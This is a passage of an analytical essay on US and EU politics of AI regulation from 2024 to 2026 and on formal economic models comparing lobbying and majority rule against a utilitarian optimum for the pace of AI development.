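In 2024, California came close to regulating the most powerful AI models. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that it regulated models by their size and ignored how people used them.

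Poll results on SB 1047 varied with who commissioned the poll. Three polls by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% to 70% support among Californians. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favour and 46% against. Few voters knew the bill well, so many were reacting to the pollster's description of it. Most of the polls suggest that Newsom's veto went against majority opinion, but this evidence is weaker than the percentages imply.

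The proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is a clearer case. The House passed it in May 2025 as part of the budget bill, which passed by a single vote. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote a newspaper article against it. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the measure, found that voters opposed it by three to one. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

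The vote was less one-sided than it looks, because even the moratorium's main sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once he knew he had lost. State governors, attorneys general, child-safety groups and the music industry had all campaigned against the moratorium, so unorganised voters did not beat the industry by themselves. Many of these opponents had a concentrated stake, since the moratorium would have taken power from state officials and could have weakened laws protecting performers' voices.

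In November 2025, Republicans were again circulating language to block state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order in December directing the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state laws, including one like Colorado's.

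Pressure on lawmakers can succeed without a court ruling. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination. Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with one based mainly on notices to the public, according to Broadband Breakfast. The lawsuits may not have been decisive, since Governor Jared Polis already had doubts about the original law when he signed it. Connecticut's governor, by contrast, signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though a technology trade association had asked him to veto it.

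In Congress, the proposals have become steadily narrower. A draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have blocked state laws for three years instead of ten, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reported. Trahan's November rewrite would protect stricter state laws altogether. The law firm WilmerHale, in its client briefing *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), considers broad pre-emption unlikely in the new Congress, partly because the senator likely to chair the lead committee on AI opposes it.

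### The laws that passed

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. It dropped the earlier bill's shutdown and audit requirements and its liability for catastrophic harm. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while technology trade associations opposed it.

New York followed the same path within a single bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after securing amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the rest close to SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but said they also wanted a federal law. Illinois has since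 adopted its own version, SB 315, and the law firm WilmerHale says New York and Illinois have replicated California's law.

None of these laws requires a developer to slow down. A company might delay a release because it would be embarrassed to publish what its tests found, but a company that discloses a danger may generally carry on. California and New York each enacted a law that mainly requires disclosure instead of a bill that could have stopped a release.

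### The accord, the European delay and the months since

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with Trump that committed their companies to internal controls, board supervision and external audits. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that the government would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

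Most Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, but the accord mostly leaves that job to the companies. It did lead to some government activity. Hashim and Irwin (2026) write in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a new federal Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks and ordered work on incident reporting at its first meeting.

The European Union postponed part of its AI Act, a binding law. Duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. Large European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in 2025, and the European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. In a 2025 Eurobarometer survey,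 84% of Europeans said that AI at work needed careful management, but the survey had no question about a delay. The postponed rules concern how firms use AI, so they have little direct effect on how fast laboratories train models.

The US Congress had passed no law on the safety of advanced models by early December 2026. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, described in the same briefing, would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. The group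 Irreplaceable has launched a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt all development of the most advanced models, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*.

### How often the majority got its way

| Decision | What polls favoured | What large AI firms wanted | Outcome | Did the majority win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Signing, in most polls | Mostly a veto | Vetoed | No |
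| Ten-year moratorium on state laws, July 2025 | Rejection | Mostly passage | Senate removed it | Yes |
| Pre-emption in the defence bill, late 2025 | Rejection, judging by the moratorium poll | Mostly passage | Left out | Yes |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Rejection, judging by the moratorium poll | Mostly in favour | Signed | No |
| Disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2025–26 | Rules in general | Divided | Enacted | Yes, three times |
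| White House accord, September 2026 | A role for government | Six firms signed | Voluntary commitments | No |
| EU delay of high-risk rules, 2026 | Careful management in general | Delay | Delayed | Probably not |

The outcome agreed with the majority in five of nine decisions, counting the three state laws separately. That is much more often than the popular version of the argument would suggest, but it overstates the majority's influence. Two of the five only prevented a change, so status quo bias favoured the majority, and the other three were disclosure laws. No training limit or licence came to a vote, and the count leaves out proposals that never did, which include most of what the industry had to fear.

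The sample is also small, and the choice of rows affects the result. Adding the Colorado rewrite and the Connecticut law would leave the score at about half. Pollsters asked about the measure itself only for SB 1047 and the moratorium. In the other rows, the majority's view is inferred from more general questions.

The companies were also divided whenever the majority won something new. They were more united in supporting the accord and in opposing SB 1047, although Anthropic hesitated over the bill. With so few cases this could be chance, but the pattern fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that money matters less when wealthy groups are on both sides.

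### Which companies want speed

OpenAI wants the federal government alone to regulate AI, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports the state laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A company can easily support a rule in public, so what it asks for in private meetings also matters. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) quotes Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, as saying that the companies lobby as much for industrial policy that supports them as against regulation. Faster permits and power connections for data centres would speed up AI development even if every company also accepted safety audits.

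The clearest statement in favour of slower development came from a developer. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman said he agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match that commitment.

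This fits the race described earlier, in which a developer can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still build as fast as it can. But a developer that only wanted credit for caution, and expected nobody to agree to a slowdown, could write the same essay. A developer's choices about collective measures are therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its speed is. One choice to watch is OpenAI's request for antitrust protection when competitors share information, which Infobae lists among the company's lobbying subjects. Companies would need some such protection to agree on a slower pace. They could also use it to share safety findings without slowing down or, if Congress drafted it carelessly, to divide up a market.

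Chipmakers and investors have less reason than AI laboratories to want even a collective slowdown. When two laboratories race, each reduces the other's gains, but Nvidia sells chips to both. According to Infobae, Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, and its 2026 spending had already passed the 2025 total by September. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) summarises the view of the investors behind Leading the Future as being that AI means abundance and that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. But the split does not always follow company lines. At OpenAI, Brockman helps to fund Leading the Future, while Altman has agreed that the industry must manage its pace.

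Some of the money in AI politics supports regulation, including Public First's spending in the midterms, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. This contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI and told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The premise that industry wants speed holds fairly well for the decisions companies have faced, such as moratoriums on state rules and easier permits, but less well for a binding limit on every developer at once, which no legislature has put to a vote.

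### Whether the leading firms' rules are capture of another kind

Stigler would expect established companies to seek rules that keep out rivals. A leading developer endorsed SB 53, but the law's burden is too small to keep many rivals out. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a start-up pays little or nothing. Middle-sized challengers bear the heaviest burden relative to their revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that equals 1% of revenue for a company just above the threshold and 0.025% for a company with $20 billion.

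In a more plausible form of capture, leading companies support weak rules to prevent strong ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing safety frameworks before SB 53 required it, so the law mostly obliged them to continue and obliged any competitor that hadn't published one to start. New York then copied SB 53's text in place of a ban on dangerous releases. Legislators can do this without acting in bad faith, because it is easy to adopt a text that another state has enacted and companies already accept.

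California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence against some lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their models. Injured people would find it harder to win compensation. That is close to pure client politics, unless certification prevents more harm than the lost lawsuits would have deterred. The certifying bodies might also compete for developers' business by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did with mortgage securities before 2008. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and meet standards of independence, which would reduce that danger. It would also help to create a profession with its own concentrated interest in requiring audits.

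Supporters of pre-emption also use the argument about entrenchment. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, told the panel that Keith covered that differing state rules burden small businesses most. His association represents large technology companies, which would also benefit from a single national standard. Its economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate assumes most of what it is supposed to show. The complaint about small businesses may still be valid, but an exemption by size, like the one in SB 53, would address much of it without pre-emption.

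A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence of good faith if the rule burdens the company more than it burdens its rivals. Anthropic's support for SB 53 does not meet this standard, because the law required Anthropic to change little. Its support for state laws over a single federal law is slightly stronger evidence, because it must comply with all of them. Support for a licensing rule that let the government refuse Anthropic a licence would be much stronger evidence.

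### Other explanations for the gap

Status quo bias is another possible reason, besides organised interests, why Congress hasn't slowed AI. Many popular proposals fail because of this bias, as the rates in Gilens and Page's data show. If it were the only reason, popular technology bills should fail about equally often whether or not the industry opposes them.

A rough comparison of two popular bills suggests that organised opposition matters. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them. Meta and Google supported it, and it passed the House by 409 to 2 and became law in May 2025. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms protect children from harmful features, passed the Senate by 91 to 3 in 2024. Meta's trade association fought it, the House never voted on it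 that year, and companies were still lobbying on a version in the autumn of 2026. Both bills faced the same obstacles in Congress, but civil-liberties groups also opposed the second, which is broader and raises harder questions about free speech. A convincing test would compare dozens of popular technology bills, matched for cost and scope.

Competition with China is the reason the administration gives most often. Chip exports are a good test of that reason, because there it conflicts with Nvidia's interest. By May 2026 the administration had approved Chinese purchases of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues cite, though none had shipped. This suggests that fear of China alone doesn't set policy. Nvidia and its defenders reply that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so an administration sincere about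 competing with China might approve the sales too. In November the government tightened the rules, after reports that a woman with whom Huang had had an affair was a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. The timing fits either a real security concern or a fear of the political damage from ignoring one.

Trump's own views may matter more than either. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that he threatened before the midterms to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost. He sees AI as vital to global competition and to the stock market, according to WPXI. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, though the industry's interests had changed little in between.

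It is still hard to separate a president's views from those of his supporters. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in 2024 partly because of Biden's approach to AI, and the Campaign Legal Center describes AI companies and executives joining the rush to fund Trump's inauguration. Donors may have changed his mind or backed a candidate who already agreed with them. Cases where he and the companies disagree are the most useful for telling which. If the largest developers ask Congress for binding rules and he vetoes them, his own views explain the result better than their lobbying does. His government has already acted against a developer at least once, halting the launch of Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026 over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS.

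Alternatively, policy may have lagged behind voters who began to care only recently. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but by November 2026 the leading House bill would protect the stricter state laws. Lobbying grew rapidly over the same period, so if money alone set policy, we might have expected Congress to move the other way. But party control also changed, and companies probably lobbied more because they were losing, so this evidence is hard to interpret. The new Congress offers a better test. If the obstacle was a lack of public attention, Congress should now pass popular AI measures even where companies object. If organised interests still have the advantage on matters that get little public attention, those laws should have narrow definitions, long deadlines and small fines, much as the RAISE Act did.

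Legislators may also hesitate because they don't know which rule would work. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills introduced in the current Congress, and WPXI reports no consensus on which ideas belong in a final law. Newsom's decisions fit this explanation. When he vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of academics for advice, and he signed SB 53 after they recommended transparency and incident reporting. Rules that produce information might well be the first choice of a cautious official with no donors to please, but an official who wanted to satisfy both voters and companies would choose them too.

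How legislators respond to the reports California has required since January 2026 should help to tell these motives apart. If uncertainty is holding them back, serious incident reports should lead them to tighten the rules, and reassuring ones should lead them to stop. If companies are holding them back, they will have reasons to leave the rules alone whatever the reports contain.

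## Lobbying and majority rule measured against the utilitarian optimum

AI companies won some of these decisions and lost others. Where they won against the majority, the result may still have been better than what the majority wanted, because a majority can outvote people who have more to lose. This supports a serious defence of lobbying, which is that majority rule ignores how much people care, but people who care more spend more on politics, so lobbying moves policy towards the utilitarian optimum, the pace with the highest total welfare. The weakest step is the claim that people who care more spend more, because a group's spending also depends on how rich and well organised it is.

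### What a vote leaves out

Majority rule counts votes without weighing how strongly voters care about the outcome. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this the intensity problem in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), and he doubted that any constitutional rule could solve it. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2012) gives an example in which 51% of people slightly prefer candidate A and 49% strongly prefer candidate B. Majority rule elects A, although B would do more for total welfare.

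*Simple Majority Voting*, a chapter of James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, describes a township of 100 farmers who share the cost of repairing local roads, each of which serves only four or five of them. Suppose a repair costs $1,000, or $10 a farmer, and is worth $300 to each of the five farmers on that road, for a total benefit of $1,500. If the farmers vote on each road separately, every such repair will be voted down 95 to 5.

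The farmers can solve this by trading votes. Buchanan and Tullock argued that trading changes the outcome only when the minority cares more than the majority, but they also showed that it leads to too much repair. Suppose a repair is worth only $150 to each of the five farmers on a road, or $750 in total, which is less than it costs. The 55 farmers on 11 roads can still agree to repair all 11. All 100 farmers then pay $110 each, but only those 55 gain $150. If the others make similar deals and the township repairs all 20 roads, everybody pays $200 for something worth $150.

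In the second case, each of the five farmers on a road cares much more about it than each of the other 95 does, but the five together gain less than the 95 lose. A minority with intense preferences should win only if its total stake is larger, but vote trading doesn't ensure this. Something similar can happen when Congress puts AI policy into a larger bill. The House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, so members who wanted the tax cuts in that bill had to vote for the moratorium too.

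Elections partly reflect how strongly people care, because people can choose not to vote. In Krishna and Morgan's model, a citizen votes if their stake, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the election, is larger than the cost of voting. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but the 10% who prefer B care more than nine times as much. B's supporters will turn out at more than nine times the rate of A's, and B will win. Majority rule can therefore choose the utilitarian outcome in a large election with voluntary voting, without any lobbying.

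When citizens choose whether to vote, an election reaches the utilitarian optimum only if the winner needs a simple majority. Krishna and Morgan calculate that if A needs two-thirds of the votes to win, the election gives the welfare of B's supporters four times the weight of A's. A law to slow AI usually needs 60 of 100 votes in the US Senate. The factor of four doesn't apply there, because senators aren't citizens deciding whether to turn out, but the threshold still favours whichever side prefers existing law, however little that side has at stake.

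The result has other limits. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* (Krishna and Morgan, 2015), the published version of the paper, sets out conditions on how voters' stakes, their voting costs and the size of the electorate vary, and shows that elections can miss the utilitarian outcome when those conditions fail. The model covers an election on a single issue. Someone who votes because of AI has to choose between candidates who differ on many other issues, and the winner can't tell from the turnout why that person voted. Turnout also depends on what voters believe is at stake, and few have a reason to study that closely.

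### What spending reveals

Politicians may learn more from letters, marches and donations than from votes, because people who barely care won't spend the time or money to write, march or donate. *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action* (Hill, 2022) models this with two voters who want one policy and a third who wants the opposite. Each voter gains 1 from getting their way if they care a little and more than 1 if they care a lot. Candidates want only votes, and they know what each voter wants but not how much they care. They side with the lone voter if that voter cares at least as much as the other two combined, because voters who care a lot respond more to a change in policy.

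Suppose each voter has a one-in-four chance of caring a lot, which makes getting their way worth 6. When everybody who cares a lot takes political action, the candidates side with the lone voter only if that voter acts and the other two don't, which happens 14% of the time. The lone voter then gains 6 and the others lose 1 each, so total welfare rises by 4. This gain averages 0.56 over all elections, but political action lowers total welfare by an average of 0.42, leaving a net gain of 0.14. If getting their way were worth 5 instead of 6 to voters who care a lot, the net gain would be zero.

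Hill concludes that political action raises total welfare only if people with strong preferences care more than five times as much as everyone else. Even then, the majority is worse off on average. This claim is much weaker than the popular defence of lobbying, because it requires a large difference in intensity and because signalling uses up some of the benefit.

It also depends on people acting on what they care about, which Olson's theory says members of large groups often won't do. Hill avoids this problem by assuming that candidates believe a group cares intensely only if every member acts. No member can then leave the work to others, because one absence would ruin the signal. No politician judges a movement of millions this way. In the earlier lobbying example, a citizen with $100,000 at stake gave nothing, and would still have given nothing with $1 million at stake. A politician who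 took this as a sign of indifference would be mistaken.

Lefebvre and Martimort (2019), in *When Olson Meets Dahl*, model two opposed groups that offer a policymaker money and are both weakened by free riding. If everyone in a group knows what the policy is worth to each of the others, the group can ask each member to pay up to that amount, and competition between the two lobbies gives both sides the right weight. If members know only their own stakes, each has a reason to understate theirs and let the others pay. The group then offers less money and asks for a milder policy.

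Under this theory, a large group may raise nothing if some of its members could have no stake, because everybody can claim to be one of them. It can still form if even the least concerned member is known to care somewhat. This is a problem for a public campaign on AI risk, because many people sincerely think there is no risk, and anyone who wants to keep their money can say the same. An AI developer would find it harder to convince other developers that it doesn't mind how Congress regulates AI.

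Wealth also distorts the signal that lobbying gives. Esteban and Ray, in *Inequality, Lobbying, and Resource Allocation*, model a government that wants to give a limited number of permits to the firms that would use them best. It can't see how productive or rich each firm is, so it judges by how hard they lobby. Suppose a start-up would create $10 million of value with a permit and an established firm would create $8 million. The established firm has cash, but the start-up must borrow on terms so bad that each dollar of lobbying costs it $2. The start-up will spend at most $5 million on lobbying and the established firm up to $8 million, so the government gives the permit to the wrong firm.

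Nobody in this example is corrupt. In an earlier version of the argument, *Wealth constraints, lobbying and the efficiency of public allocation*, Esteban and Ray (2000) say the problem arises when the cost of raising another dollar varies with wealth. In the later paper, they show that decisions improve when everyone's wealth rises by the same proportion. Small transfers from rich to poor can make decisions worse, because they also change which firms lobby, but a large enough move towards equality always improves them.

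Hill replies that giving $1,000 reduces a billionaire's welfare much less than that of someone living from one payday to the next, so the billionaire must give far more to show the same intensity of preference. Politicians who understand this will discount large gifts from rich people, at least roughly, since they can often tell who is rich. But a campaign can buy the same advertising with Marc Andreessen's $25 million whether or not the gift shows that he cares, so a politician may understand how little it shows and still want it.

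The argument's first claim, that votes ignore intensity, is a reason to record intensity somehow, but lobbying is only one way to do it. Alessandra Casella has proposed storable votes, which let people skip votes on issues they care less about and cast more on the ones they care about most. Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl have proposed quadratic voting, in which the cost of casting votes is the square of their number. Each additional vote costs more than the last, so a person who cares three times as much as a neighbour will cast about three times as many votes, not all the votes they can afford. If everybody starts with the same budget of votes, these systems measure intensity without measuring wealth. No legislature uses either one to decide AI policy, so in practice the choice is between elections and lobbying as they are.

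### Three outcomes for a hundred people

A small model can show when lobbying brings policy nearer to the optimum than majority rule does. Suppose person i wants a pace of x, on the same scale from 0 to 10, and loses

s(p − x)²

when the actual pace is p. Here s is the person's intensity, and it can differ between people, as can x. The total loss is the sum of these losses. It is smallest where a tiny change in pace would leave it unchanged, which means that the sum of s(p − x) over everyone is zero. Solving for p gives

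optimal pace = (sum of s × x) / (sum of s)

The utilitarian optimum is the average of the paces people want, weighted by the intensity of their preferences. At any other pace, the total loss is higher by the sum of all the intensities multiplied by the square of the distance from the optimum. So in this model, a pace closer to the optimum is always better.

Majority rule produces the median of the paces people want, however strongly they want them. Lobbying produces the same weighted average as the utilitarian optimum, except that organised people count k times as much as everyone else. Here k is (1 + a)/a, from Grossman and Helpman's model of lobbying, where a is how much a government values public welfare relative to contributions.

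In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 64 want AI development to proceed at a pace of 2, 28 want 5 and 8 want 8. Only the eight who want the fastest pace have a lobby. The preferred paces are invented. The 64 matches the share of adults in the AP-NORC poll who said AI was developing too fast, but the poll didn't ask what pace they would prefer.

If everyone has the same intensity, the optimum is (64 × 2 + 28 × 5 + 8 × 8)/100, or 3.32. The median is 2, because more than half the people want that pace. If k is 5, the eight organised people count as 40, and lobbying produces a pace of (128 + 140 + 320)/132, or 4.45.

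| Case | Optimum | Majority rule | Lobbying | Nearer to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal intensities, k = 5 | 3.32 | 2 | 4.45 | Lobbying |
| Equal intensities, k = 11 | 3.32 | 2 | 5.40 | Majority rule |
| The 64 care three times as much, k = 5 | 2.58 | 2 | 3.25 | Majority rule |
| The 8 care five times as much, k = 5 | 4.45 | 2 | 6.40 | Lobbying |
| The 64 want 4 instead of 2, k = 5 | 4.60 | 4 | 5.42 | Majority rule |

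In every row, majority rule produces a speed below the utilitarian optimum and lobbying produces one above it. Majority rule gives no weight to the 36 people who want to go faster, while lobbying gives too much weight to 8 of them. With equal intensities, lobbying comes closer to the optimum as long as k is below about 5.9. At that value the two are equally far from it, which in Grossman and Helpman's terms means that the government would give up about 20 cents in contributions to spare the public a loss of one dollar.

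Nobody knows what k is for AI. The estimates in a 1997 draft of Goldberg and Maggi's study of American trade protection imply a k of 1.01 to 1.02, at which lobbying would put the pace within a hundredth of a step of the optimum. But those estimates are unreliable for the reasons given earlier, and they concern quotas and other non-tariff barriers in 1983. *Special Interest Groups and Economic Policy* (Grossman and Helpman 2000) describes a later model in which parties give contributions less weight when more voters know what the parties propose. So k may be small for a question that makes the news, such as a moratorium, and much larger for a detail such as a bill's definition of a covered developer.

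The fourth row shows why spending is a poor guide to intensity. If the eight people care five times as much as everyone else, the optimum is 4.45. Lobbying produces the same pace in the first row, where the eight care no more than anyone else but have a lobby that makes them count five times. Someone who saw only the pace couldn't tell whether it was ideal or more than a step too fast. The defence of lobbying assumes that the extra weight comes from intensity. If the eight both care more and have a lobby, they get extra weight twice, and the pace rises to 6.40.

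Even so, majority rule does worse than lobbying in that row, because it ignores a minority with a very large stake. If faster AI matters enormously to a few people, a policy that most people dislike can be closer to the best one. Critics of lobbying sometimes miss this and assume that an unpopular policy must be harmful.

The last row differs from the first only in that the 64 cautious people want a pace of 4 instead of 2. If the actual pace were 5, they would tell a pollster in either case that AI was moving too fast. But majority rule is much closer to the optimum in the last row, and lobbying is closer than majority rule only if k is below about 3.7. The case for letting a lobby override the majority is therefore weaker when the majority's wishes are more moderate. A poll that asks only whether AI is moving too fast doesn't measure how moderate they are.

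The model makes lobbying look better in one respect, by assuming that the government knows how much unorganised people care and would choose the optimal pace if nobody lobbied. Suppose instead that politicians start from the majority's pace of 2 and lobbying pulls them part of the way towards 8. With equal intensities, a pull of 22% reaches the optimum. At 44%, the pace is as far above the optimum as the majority's pace is below it, and any stronger pull is worse than majority rule. A little lobbying can therefore improve on the majority's choice, but no mechanism stops the lobby at 22%.

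### Cases where the ranking is clear

In the first version of the model, the size of lobbying's error has a simple formula. Let f be the organised people's share of all the intensity in the population, and let D be the average pace they want minus the average pace that everybody else wants. The distance from the optimum is

f(1 − f)(k − 1)D / (1 + (k − 1)f)

With equal intensities, f is 0.08 and D is 5.09, so at k = 5 the distance is 1.13.

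The error disappears if everyone is organised, because f is then 1. Dixit, Grossman and Helpman prove a more general result in *Common Agency and Coordination*. When lobbies' offers truthfully reflect what each policy is worth to them, the government chooses an efficient policy, meaning one that can't be changed to benefit any of them without making another worse off. Lobbying then does at least as well as majority rule, although by Lefebvre and Martimort's argument this requires that group members don't hide their stakes.

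The error also disappears if organised people want, on average, the same pace as everyone else, because D is then 0. Even a very small organised group can meet this condition if it is representative of the public. The AI companies and investors who lobby most are not representative, even though they disagree with each other.

Majority rule gives the utilitarian optimum when the median preferred pace equals the average weighted by how much people care. If 30 people want a pace of 2, 40 want 5 and 30 want 8, and all of them care equally, both are 5, and lobbying can't improve on the vote. *When Does Majority Rule Supply Public Goods Efficiently?* restates a similar result by the economist Howard Bowen, that voters choose the efficient amount of public spending if they pay equal shares of the tax and the values they place on the spending are spread symmetrically. The paper notes that these conditions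 are unlikely to hold where incomes are spread unevenly. They are unlikely to hold for AI either, since a few founders have far more to gain from speed than any single cautious person has to gain from a slowdown.

Pivato (2014) gives a more hopeful result for majority rule. Under plausible assumptions about how people's preferences arise, a large population will almost always meet a condition under which the utilitarian outcome also beats every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote. A population can't meet that condition if the minority's total stake is larger than the majority's. Defenders of lobbying claim that the minority who want faster AI development do have the larger total stake, so whether the result applies to AI depends on whether that claim is true.

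Lobbying also brings the pace closer to the optimum than majority rule does if the lobby agrees with the majority. Suppose that the eight organised people come from the 64 who want a pace of 2, and that nobody who wants speed has a lobby. At k = 5, the pace is 3.0. However large k becomes, the pace stays between the majority's choice of 2 and the optimum of 3.32. This is odd, because lobbying does better than majority rule only because the pace stays faster than the majority wants. The result follows from the assumption that the government would choose the optimum if nobody lobbied.

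More realistically, both sides have lobbies. If eight of the 64 organise as well as the eight who want speed, the pace at k = 5 is 3.98 instead of 4.45, and the error falls from 1.13 to 0.66. Unlike weakening the first lobby, adding a second still helps when politicians value contributions highly, but only if the second lobby wants something close to what the cautious public wants. The network that campaigned for stricter rules in the midterms didn't ask for a much slower pace, so it probably offset less of the error than its budget would suggest.

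### When going too fast can't be undone

In the model, going one step too fast is exactly as bad as going one step too slow. This assumption is reasonable for the price of electricity or the speed at which offices adopt chatbots, because governments can correct mistakes about these. It fails if going too fast could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

In the first row of the table, majority rule produces a pace of 2 and a total loss of 540, while lobbying produces a pace of 4.45 and a total loss of about 494, which is about 46 lower. But the 100 people might have chosen their preferred pace by thinking about jobs, prices and new medicines, and overlooked a small risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 for each person, or 100,000 in total. If the faster pace adds even a 1 in 2,200 chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is about 46, which cancels lobbying's advantage.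 With any greater added risk, majority rule gives the better outcome, although lobbying is still nearer to the pace that is optimal in the model.

Some people surely considered catastrophe, which may be why they want a pace of 2. Adding the risk again would then count it twice. But a person's ideal pace doesn't show how quickly their losses grow on either side of it. Suppose everyone loses three times as much when the pace is too fast for them as when it is too slow by the same amount. The optimum falls to 2.58 and lobbying produces 3.25, the same numbers as when the 64 cared three times as much, and majority rule is better. These paces are too fast only for the 64, so tripling that kind of loss has the same effect as tripling their intensity.

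A government that goes too slowly can also speed up later, once it has learned that the technology is safe. The harm from the mistake is then the welfare lost in the meantime. How long the delay lasts depends on politics, because status quo bias protects strict laws as well as lax ones. If Congress capped the size of training runs and the cap turned out to be pointless, 41 senators could keep it in place for years. Sceptics of regulation are right that today's legislators can't bind future ones to loosen a law. An expiry date in the law would make a promise to loosen it more credible.

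Going slowly can also cause irreversible harm. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment that faster AI would have discovered loses as much as a victim of a catastrophe. In the example, if the slower pace caused one additional death for every 2,200 people, those deaths would offset the risk that made majority rule better. This comparison covers only people alive today, so it leaves out everyone who would never be born if the catastrophe were extinction.

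Slowing down could also let a more reckless developer, perhaps in another country, take the lead. In that case, the slower pace might raise the chance of catastrophe, and the asymmetry would favour speed. In the example, each hundredth of a percentage point of added risk counts 10 units against whichever pace adds it. So people who agree that a catastrophe would be far worse than a delay can still disagree about whether to slow down, if they disagree about how China's developers would respond.

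## Whose welfare counts, and in what currency

The model of a hundred people calculated the best pace by adding up how strongly each person felt about it. It didn't specify the units for strength of feeling, it left out everybody outside the hundred, and it assumed that people want what is good for them. Changing any of these can move the best pace, sometimes beyond both the majority's choice and the lobby's.

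### A dollar is not a unit of welfare

Lobbies and cost-benefit analysts usually measure stakes by willingness to pay, the most money a person would pay for a policy. But a dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. If welfare is logarithmic, as in the earlier example of the AI executive, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. An extra dollar then adds a thousand times as much welfare for someone who consumes $50,000 a year as for someone who consumes $50 million.

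Suppose faster AI lets a founder consume $55 million a year instead of $50 million, and costs 1,000 workers $2,500 each out of their $50,000. The founder would pay up to $5 million a year for the policy and the workers would pay about half that to stop it, so it is efficient in dollars. But if utility is logarithmic in consumption, the founder gains only as much welfare as one worker would from a $5,000 raise, and the workers together lose about 540 times that. Pressure groups in Becker's model also compete in dollars, so a policy can prevail there and still lower total welfare.

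The usual defence is that the founder could repay the workers in full and still be better off. If the government collects the money and gives it to the workers, everybody gains. But it often doesn't, and nobody can repay people who have died in a catastrophe.

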